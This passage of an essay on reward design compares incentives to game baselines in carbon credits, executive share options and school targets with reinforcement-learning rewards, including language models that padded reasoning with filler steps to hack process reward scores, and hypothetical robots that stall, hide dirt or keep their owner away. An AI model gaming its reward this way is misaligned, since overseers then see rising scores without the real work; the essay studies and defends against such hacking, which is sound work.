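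Other records look wrong. Before the projects began, Russia reported SF₆ emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year, yet two projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. Some monitoring reports listed more HFC-23 burned than generated. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said that "as researchers we can not prove the fraud". If plants inflated their reports, they earned the same reward by falsifying a measurement instead of running a real cycle.

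Burning the extra gas keeps nearly all of it out of the air, so the harm comes from the credits. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that a country that buys a credit can emit another tonne of its own. If the seller made the gas only to burn it, nothing offsets that tonne.

In response to the earlier findings about the Clean Development Mechanism, the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 and the European Union banned these credits from its market as of 2013, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues (Newsletter #14)* (2011). A later version of the method credits waste only up to a rate of 1 per cent. That should remove the reward for raising the rate, because even the plant that reached 1.1 per cent stayed above the new cap. However, the bans removed much of the demand for credits at about the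 same time, so a later fall in waste would not show which measure had worked.

A cap on the waste rate also leaves some reward for unneeded production. With a cap of 1 per cent and credits at $10 each, every tonne of HCFC-22 still brings in $1,170. Carbon Market Watch had proposed a cap of 0.2 per cent, which would cut this to $234. Charging plants for each tonne of HFC-23 they make would remove the profit from the cycle, but the scheme was voluntary, so a plant could avoid the charge by staying out.

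Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, argues that lower caps would not solve a deeper problem. Suppose a firm will open a polluting plant only if it expects credits for cleaning up. The scheme's board would prefer that the plant not open, and may announce that it will refuse to issue credits. But once the plant is running, the board has to choose between issuing credits and letting the gas escape, so it issues them. The firm can predict this, so it opens the plant. In Calel's model, repeated dealings between the firm and the board don't help, because the firm does best by always building. He recommends that the board bind itself to refusing credits, or that governments pay for the clean-up directly through a common fund. The model describes firms deciding whether to produce at all, but the actual scheme excluded new HCFC-22 plants.

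### Share options and the price on the grant date

A share option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. If the share is worth $60 when the executive uses an option granted at $50, the gain is $10. If the price had been $48 on the grant date, the gain would be $12. The grant-date price is therefore a baseline, and executives can influence it by choosing when to release news.

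Aboody and Kasznik (*CEO stock option awards and the timing of corporate voluntary disclosures*, 2000) studied 2,039 option grants to chief executives at 572 firms between 1992 and 1996. They chose firms that made grants on a fixed schedule, so the executives knew the date in advance and could not easily move it. Aboody and Kasznik predicted that executives would release bad news before a grant and delay good news until after it. Share prices, analysts' earnings forecasts and the companies' own announcements all fitted the prediction.

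The incentive was substantial. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999) reports that the average grant covered 65,000 options, and that each dollar off the exercise price was worth $44,200 to the executive. The gain is less than $65,000 because the share price may never rise far enough for an option to be worth using. Executives whose grants came shortly before earnings announcements had particularly high estimated gains, and so had more reason to manage the news.

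This lowers the baseline, as a language model rewarded for correcting itself can do by writing a poor first draft. But holding back good news lowers the measured price without making the business worse, just as the cleaning robot could smear the inspector's lens before the nine o'clock photograph without touching the floor. The executive can repeat this with each year's new grant.

The main rival explanation is that companies time the grants rather than the news. Yermack examined 620 grants made to chief executives between 1992 and 1994 and found that the shares outperformed the market by more than 2 per cent in the 50 trading days after a grant. He concluded that executives received options shortly before good news, and rejected the idea that they had moved the announcements. *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* found that prices fell before unscheduled grants and rose afterwards,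 partly because of market-wide movements that executives could hardly have predicted. Companies probably chose some of the grant dates retroactively, when they knew which day had a low price.

Fixed schedules make both of these tricks difficult, so the study by Aboody and Kasznik is better evidence about the timing of news. But fixed schedules only partly solve the problem, because executives who can't choose the day of the measurement can still influence what the market knows on that day.

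Evidence on whether regulation helped is indirect. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* examined when executives used their options, not when they received them. Executives who planned to sell the shares at once released more good news beforehand, while those who planned to keep them released more bad news. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company reporting, generally reduced this behaviour but didn't end it.

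### School targets and the ratchet principle

When a manager bases next year's target on this year's result, doing well now makes the next bonus harder to earn. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed this problem for an enterprise that must weigh today's reward against harder targets later. In the standard example, planners raised a Soviet factory's quota after every good year, so the factory did best by producing less than it could.

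North Carolina introduced a similar incentive in the 1996–97 school year. If a school's test scores beat a target calculated from its pupils' earlier scores, the principal and all the teachers received a bonus. *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2015) tests whether schools held down earlier scores to keep later targets low.

His model starts with one extra point on this year's average score. A fraction h of that point carries over into next year's score because the pupils have learned more, while next year's target rises by k points. If k is larger than h, the school finds it harder to beat next year's target. With n tested grades still to come at the same school and a discount factor γ, the value of the extra point falls from 1 to

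1 − γ(k − h)(1 + γh + … + (γh)ⁿ⁻¹).

In a simple version of the model, effort is proportional to this value. A school sets no targets for a pupil after their final grade there, so the value for that grade stays at 1. The table uses invented values of h = 0.8, k = 0.9 and γ = 1 to show the pattern for schools that end after grades 5, 6 and 8.

| Grade | School ends after grade 5 | After grade 6 | After grade 8 |
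|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The model predicts that schools ending after grade 5 will try hardest in that grade, because a different school has to beat the resulting scores. The gap between these schools and the ones that continue to grade 8 should also be wider in grade 5 than in grade 4.

Macartney checked both predictions with scores from 1994 to 2005. After adjusting for differences in pupils, teachers and location, he found that grade 5 scores rose after the reform by 8.8 points in schools that ended at grade 5 and by 7.3 points in schools that continued to grade 8. The difference was 1.46 points before rounding, compared with only 0.47 in grade 4. The gap between those two differences is 0.99 points, or 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. This effect is sizeable,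 since differences between teachers account for 8 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation.

The subtraction removes anything that affected grades 4 and 5 equally, such as better-off families moving to one type of school. Macartney also tested other explanations. Schools that continued to grade 8 were mostly rural, but he found signs of the same behaviour in rural, suburban and urban areas. The estimated effects were smaller when he pretended that the reform had started in a later year. When he kept only schools that never changed their range of grades, the effect for schools ending after grade 8 grew to 1.66 points. The effect for schools ending after grade 6 was 0.83 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

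Principals could also have produced the pattern by moving their best teachers between grades. Teachers who had stayed in the same grade since the reform accounted for about half of the total effect, so reassignment can't explain all of it. The data don't measure effort directly, so Macartney infers it from the scores.

This is a mild form of lowered baseline. Scores rose in every type of school, so the longer-range schools didn't make their pupils worse than before. Their scores rose less than they could have, because each grade's result was also the starting point for the next.

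To remove the incentive, Macartney proposes lowering k until it equals h, so that an extra point this year raises next year's score and target by the same amount. He didn't observe a rule change that had this effect. However, an easier target may give schools less reason to work hard in the current year.

In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, had people play workers and firms, where a firm could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated this, whether conditions favoured workers or firms.

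## Paying for the state itself

If a school earned its bonus for its pupils' scores rather than for beating a target based on earlier scores, it would have no reason to hold those earlier scores down. But it could also earn the bonus just because its pupils arrived well prepared. Rewarding a state instead of a change removes the incentive to go backwards but creates other problems, most of which depend on how long an episode lasts and whether the agent controls its length.

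### Three state-based rewards

Let Φₜ be the score after step t of an episode with T steps. Without discounting, a designer can choose among these totals:

- The score at every step: Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_T.
- A charge for every step outside the desired state: −(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T), where c is zero in the desired state and positive elsewhere.
- The final state only: Φ_T.

Suppose the cleaning robot's score is 10 minus the units of dirt on the floor, and it loses 1 point per unit of dirt at the end of each step in its 100-step shift. If it cleans the floor once and leaves it clean, nine units remain after the first step, eight after the second and so on, so it loses 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 points. If it keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, it loses those 45 points in every 11-step cycle, plus 10 for the step in which it empties its bag. Over nine cycles it loses 495 points, and the last step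 leaves nine units on the floor, which brings the total to 504.

| Schedule | Score at every step | Charge for dirt | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once and stop | 955 | −45 | 10 |
| Dump nine times | 496 | −504 | 1 |
| Dump eight times, finish clean | 515 | −485 | 10 |
| Wait 90 steps, then clean | 55 | −945 | 10 |
| Never clean | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The first two rewards always differ by exactly 1,000 points here, so they rank the schedules identically. Both score cleaning once far above the other schedules. The final-state reward, like the undiscounted symmetric difference, gives the same score to all three schedules that end with a spotless floor.

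A designer could also give a flat penalty of one point for every step in which the floor isn't spotless. The robot would then lose 9 points if it cleaned once and 91 if it kept dumping all day. But a robot that removed nine of the ten units would lose as much as one that removed none, so early in training the penalty would give the robot little to learn from.

### When the agent controls the length

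The score at every step and the charge for dirt lead to different behavior once the robot can affect how long the shift lasts. Suppose the shift ends as soon as the floor is spotless. If the robot receives the score at every step, it earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points by finishing. If it stops with one unit of dirt left, it earns 45 points in the first nine steps and 9 more at each of the remaining 91, or 864 in total, so it never finishes. Under the charge for dirt, it loses 45 points by finishing and 136 by leaving one unit, so it finishes.

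The charge has the opposite weakness, because it gives the robot a reason to end the shift by any means. If the robot drives down the stairs on its first step and breaks, it is charged for ten units of dirt only once and loses 10 points, compared with 45 for cleaning the room.

A designer can solve both problems by always counting 100 steps, as though the last state persisted until the end. A robot that breaks down on the first step then loses 1,000 points, while one that finishes early keeps earning 10 points per step for the clean floor. If the designer can't fix the length, the bonus for finishing must be worth more than the points the robot could earn by stalling. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, 9 points at every step are worth 900, so the bonus would have to be about that large.

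*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, discourages stalling differently, with one-time completion bonuses and capped progress rewards. A new bulb stays in its socket once the robot has seated it, so a reward at every step for a seated bulb would encourage the robot to stand there until time ran out. The progress rewards are capped at 5 points for the ladder, 10 for the new bulb, 5 for removing the old one and 10 for disposing of it.

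Rewarding only the final state relies on the episode ending at a sensible time. With discounting, an agent that can end the episode may stop too soon. At γ = 0.9, a robot that ends its shift after nine steps with one unit of dirt left earns 3.87 points, exactly what it would earn by taking a tenth step to finish the floor.

### What the designer has to measure

Rewarding the score at every step requires a measurement at every step, while rewarding only the final state requires one. An inspector can get most of the benefit of constant measurement by visiting once, at a random step the robot can't predict. The expected reward is then the average score over the shift, which is 9.55 for cleaning once and 4.96 for dumping all day. A single visit is a noisy measurement, so the robot would need more shifts to learn.

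Rewarding the state itself doesn't fix a flawed way of measuring it. Russell and Norvig warn against judging an agent by its own opinion of its performance, since it could then get a perfect score by deluding itself. They recommend measuring the environment instead. Even then, a robot that hides dirt under a rug will earn a high reward if the sensor can't see under rugs.

They also note that two robots can achieve the same average cleanliness when one does a mediocre job all the time and the other cleans energetically but takes long breaks. A designer who prefers steadiness can penalize the square of the amount of dirt. A floor that always has five units of dirt then brings a penalty of 25 points per step, while one that alternates between zero and ten units for equal times brings an average penalty of 50.

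### Frequent feedback for a state-based objective

A reward at the end of a long episode gives the agent little guidance along the way. To provide it without changing the goal, the designer can add potential-based shaping:

reward = state-based reward + β[γΦ(next) − Φ(now)],

where β sets the strength of the guidance and Φ is zero once the episode has ended. Suppose an inspector scores the floor only at the end of the shift, and there is no discounting. With β = 1, the robot receives 1 point as it removes each unit. At the end it gets 10 points from the inspector and gives back the 10 it has already received, so the total is still 10.

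*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this arrangement to train language models in conversation. On each turn, the model receives the change in potential as its reward, except on the last turn, when it receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given. The robot's potential equals the inspector's score, so the robot receives the symmetric difference as it works. Rewarding changes and rewarding the final state can therefore be the same objective, with the reward given at different times.

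*Event2Reward* (2026) applies the formula to robots, using a trained model to estimate task progress. The estimate has to fall when the robot loses something it had achieved, or the shaping term may reward the action that caused the loss. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a progress function for each subtask, and the agent also gets a reward for success. That paper concludes that shaping doesn't affect the convergence of learning algorithms. This claim is stronger than the shaping theorem supports, and it doesn't fit the loops in the MiniGrid experiments.

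*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a small example of how shaping can alter training without changing the total reward. The potential of a two-token answer goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The tokens earn 1 and −1, which add up to zero, but updating on those credits still changes the model.

A designer can try to use this sensitivity to individual rewards to discourage stalling. Adding a positive constant c to the potential everywhere except at final states takes c(1 − γ) from the reward at each ordinary step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this with c = 1, but their agents looped about as often as before. Every episode that reaches a final state loses exactly c in total, so the ranking of those episodes stays the same. An episode that runs out of time loses slightly less, 0.96c with γ = 0.99 and their limit of 324 steps.

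Some designers keep part of the potential at the end on purpose. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, train language models on long computer tasks, such as building a clean database from six months of messy retail data. After every turn, a program compares the model's files with a hidden correct version. It computes Φ, the weighted share of the work done, which starts at 0 and falls if the model destroys finished work. The model receives a quarter of each change in Φ, plus 1 point if it submits a correct result, so the total is

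R = (1 if the submission passes) + 0.25 × Φ(final state).

The quarter point makes failed attempts useful for training. As in GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, and a model that passes 5 per cent of the time fails every attempt in 66 per cent of groups of eight. The extra term lets the algorithm rank these failures by how far they got.

A successful attempt earns 1.25 points, always more than a failed one, but the wrong policy can still have the higher average. A model that passes a tenth of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125 points, while one that never passes but always completes 60 per cent of the work averages 0.15.

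Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding Φ itself at every turn. The attempts became longer, and more of them reached the text limit before submitting anything, as expected from the argument about stalling. But this version also credited each turn only with its own reward, while the main version carried later rewards back to earlier turns, so either difference could be responsible. The average test score was 0.29 under either reward. The average for the best of five attempts was 0.40 when the model was rewarded for changes in Φ and 0.35 when it was rewarded for Φ at every turn.

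### Lucky starts

With the charge for dirt, a robot that cleans perfectly loses 1 point if it starts with two units on the floor and 45 if it starts with ten. The difference comes from the starting state, not the robot's skill. During training, the designer can correct for this by comparing attempts that start in the same state, or by subtracting the average score for that state from each attempt's score. Neither correction changes which policy is best, provided that the robot can't influence its starting state.

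If the robot can choose its room, a state-based reward encourages it to pick the cleanest, while a reward for improvement encourages it to pick the dirtiest or make one dirty. The designer can assign the rooms, or penalize the robot for all the dirt in the building from the moment it switches on. With a building-wide penalty, the robot gains nothing by choosing an easy room, because dirt elsewhere still counts. However, dirt across a whole building is harder to measure, and much of the penalty will be for dirt that a single robot could never have reached in time.

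### Useful disruption

Some work makes the state worse before it makes it better. In the earlier sofa example, exposing the dust lowers the cleanliness score from 60 to 20, and cleaning then raises it to 80. Suppose the score stays at 20 for k steps. If the robot is rewarded with the score at every step, it loses 40 points at each of those steps compared with leaving the sofa alone, and gains 20 at each later step. Moving the sofa is therefore worthwhile only if more than 2k steps remain after the score reaches 80. In an endless shift with discount factor γ, the condition is γᵏ > 2/3. The robot will accept up to 40 steps of disruption if γ = 0.99, but only three if γ = 0.9.

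The designer can fix this example by scoring all the dirt, including what is behind the sofa, because moving the sofa doesn't create any. Projects that do make a mess along the way, such as repainting a room, are harder to handle. A reward based only on the final state doesn't penalize that temporary mess, but it doesn't penalize needless mess along the way either.

A robot may also resist disruption by people. If its owner repots plants and spills six units of soil, the robot can avoid a charge by keeping the owner out of the room. The owner could pause the charge during the work, but the robot would still lose 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 points while cleaning up. Extending the pause to cover the clean-up removes that loss, but also the reason to clean quickly. Any length of pause has some drawback, and the robot must not be able to start one itself.

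### Paying for each step of reasoning

Rewarding states is not always safer than rewarding changes. Language models that solve problems in written steps provide an example. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step by estimating whether the solution is correct so far. The partial solution is the state, so adding up the scores means rewarding the state at every step.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for correct answers to mathematics problems and for the score of each step. The model learned to write many steps that contributed nothing, and eventually some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, the useful opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98 and filler such as "Step ready" scored only about 0.12, but there was so much filler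 that the total reached 146.

In that set-up, a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step was worth up to 1 point. At 0.12 points each, 42 meaningless steps were worth more than a correct answer. The cleaning robot can't earn extra this way because its shift has a fixed length. But a language model decides how many steps to write, so if the reward stays positive while nothing improves, the model earns more by writing more steps.

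Simple corrections for length were not enough. Gao and colleagues calculated the rewards for artificial solutions that repeated a step or a sentence. A padded solution could still rank above the correct one after subtracting a penalty for each step or dividing the scores by the number of steps.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then introduced two ways to limit the total. Clip replaces each step's score r with

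min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and one that scores 0.12 loses 0.78. The total can never exceed zero, so the model can't gain from extra steps. In effect, Clip is a charge for every step outside the desired state.

Delta uses differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. For a solution with K steps, step k earns

rₖ − rₖ₊₁

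if k is less than K − 1. The step before last earns its own score, and the last step earns nothing from the process reward model, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it.

Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Delta gives them rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and gives the fourth step zero. Training credits a step with all the rewards from that step onwards. The Delta rewards add up to 0.9 from the first step, 0.8 from the second and 0.3 from the third, so each of these steps is credited with its own score plus the reward for the answer. However many steps the model writes, the scores add no more than r₁, the first step's score, to the total.

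Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so a step earns more when the next step is worse. The subtraction is there to cancel the later scores, not to reward progress. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), nevertheless describes Delta as emphasising incremental progress.

The formula also leaves a small incentive to keep writing. It credits a step that ends the solution only with the reward for the answer, but it credits a step that continues the solution with that step's own score as well. If the answer will be right either way, continuing gets up to 1 point more credit. Applying Clip first removes that advantage, because a clipped score is never positive.

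The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always chose its most likely next token and when it sampled at random from its predictions.

| Training reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
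| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The figures for raw step scores come from the first pass through the training data, before performance fell further. Both repairs prevented the collapse, but there is weaker evidence that step scores then improve accuracy. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, combining Clip and Delta changed the accuracy of six models by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when they always chose the most likely token. When tokens were sampled, accuracy rose for all six, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

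### Later work on step rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that most of the trouble comes from adding up scores. In their experiments, models learned to discuss problems without solving them, because steps that merely discussed a problem scored well and steps that tried to solve it were riskier. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. It gives that step and every earlier one the lowest score, and gives later steps zero.

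If a solution's reward is its lowest step score, padding it with extra steps can't raise the reward, and the total stays within the range of a single score. With this rule, training on step scores matched training on checked answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps, while adding up the scores made training collapse at the start. The best model, which also had checked answers for a tenth of its problems, averaged 53.3 per cent across five benchmarks.

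A limit on the total doesn't prevent every exploit. Cheng and colleagues also found models that wrote only one step or none, and they changed how they calculated the baseline to prevent the one-step case. Long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker wrongly accepted could make training collapse within five updates.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cliff* that rewarding correct work can encourage longer answers even when a judge locates errors well. In their method, a stronger model finds the first mistake in a wrong solution, and training treats the steps before it more favourably than those after it. Giving a model credit for every correct token before a mistake rewards it for delaying the difficult part. When the steps before the mistake received as much positive credit as a correct solution, answers averaged 1,959 tokens and accuracy was 63.98 per cent. Without that extra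 credit, answers averaged 1,506 tokens and accuracy was 65.66 per cent.

Liu and colleagues describe PAPO, whose developers found that training on step scores alone led to collapse. They therefore use the scores only to compare the reasoning in correct answers, so a wrong answer can't gain from well-written steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe VSRM, which instead rewards each step for the change in correctness, as Setlur and colleagues' method does. It estimates correctness by finishing the solution several times.

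The quality of the scores also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a process reward model trained on human-style labels of correct steps was prone to rapid reward hacking, while one trained without such labels allowed more stable training.

### Half improvement, half state

A designer can also combine the two kinds of reward. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, studied groups of language models that first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model consults one of the others and revises its answer. A separate algorithm, MACE, learns which model to consult. If sₜ is the quality of the answer after round t, its reward is

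½[(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) + sₜ] = sₜ − ½sₜ₋₁.

Choi and colleagues added the current score because a model that is right both before and after a consultation earns nothing for improvement, even though the consultation did no harm.

The blend doesn't reward a model for getting worse and then recovering. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that stays right for two rounds earns ½ + ½ = 1, while one that goes from right to wrong and back earns −½ + 1 = ½. The second total is lower only because the reward also subtracts for declines. If the improvement half ignored them, both models would earn 1, and with any greater weight on improvement, the model that went wrong and recovered would earn more.

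Over R rounds, the blended rewards add up to

s_R + ½(s₁ + … + s_(R−1)) − ½s₀.

The first answer's score, s₀, has a negative weight. For a single revision, the total is s₁ − ½s₀, the same as Cho and colleagues' CoCoS reward with γ = 0.5, which can favour a wrong first answer. MACE avoids this problem because it only chooses which models to consult, after they have written their first answers. Using the same total to train the models' answers would give them an incentive to start with a worse answer.

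When MACE chooses a model, sₜ₋₁ is already fixed, so subtracting any share of it doesn't change which choice is best. The blend matters mainly because MACE can't observe whether the current answer is right and learns from average results across many questions. Suppose it consults model A only when the answer is already right, and the answer stays right. It consults model B only when the answer is wrong, and B corrects half of those answers.

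| Reward | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Current score only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B does better when only improvement counts because its starting answer left something to repair, while A has the higher current score because it happened to start with a better answer. Blending the two measures balances these errors here, but the exact tie depends on the numbers chosen. A fair comparison would test both models on the same starting answers.

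### A test for a proposed reward

Designers can check for these incentives before training, using a simple simulation or a spreadsheet:

1. Start in a good state. Compute the total reward for leaving and returning, and subtract the reward for staying put for the same number of steps. Try small and large losses, and use the discount factor from training.
2. Keep the end result the same and make the starting point worse. If the total rises, find out whether the agent can influence the start.
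3. Add steps that accomplish nothing, and then end the episode early without doing the work. Neither should raise the total.
4. During training, record the state separately from the reward, with a measurement that the agent never receives.

The table applies the first three checks to the cleaning robot, without discounting. Each entry is the change in total reward. The first column compares an 11-step cycle of dumping and cleaning against staying put. The second compares a start with ten units of dirt against a start with five. The third compares ten extra steps on a spotless floor against none. The fourth compares ending the shift after one idle step against cleaning a room with ten units of dirt.

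| Reward | Leave and return | Dirtier start | Extra steps | End at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase-only | +10 | +5 | 0 | −10 |
| Symmetric difference | 0 | +5 | 0 | −10 |
| Score at every step | −55 | −35 | +100 | −955 |
| Charge for dirt | −55 | −35 | 0 | +35 |
| Final state only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Average of difference and score | −27.5 | −15 | +50 | −482.5 |

A positive number is a problem only if the agent can do what the column describes. Rewarding the score at every step works well for a robot with a fixed shift, but the +100 is a serious concern for a language model that chooses how much to write. A zero means the reward neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour, so a small penalty for effort may determine whether the agent does it.

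Hu and colleagues automate checks of this kind. Before they use a task for training, 14 attempts to game its progress score must all earn zero, and the score must rise steadily over the course of a correct solution. They also keep the code that measures progress separate from the code that judges the final result, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the other.

Separate records can catch problems that the calculations miss. *Fiatlux* logs each part of the reward separately, which shows whether a robot earns its points from the task or from a side bonus. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the number of steps rose as accuracy fell, and a designer who plotted only the reward would have seen steady improvement. For the cleaning robot, the useful plot is the amount of dirt on the floor after each step. Under an increase-only reward, the robot's total climbs to 91 points while the dirt keeps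 returning to ten units.
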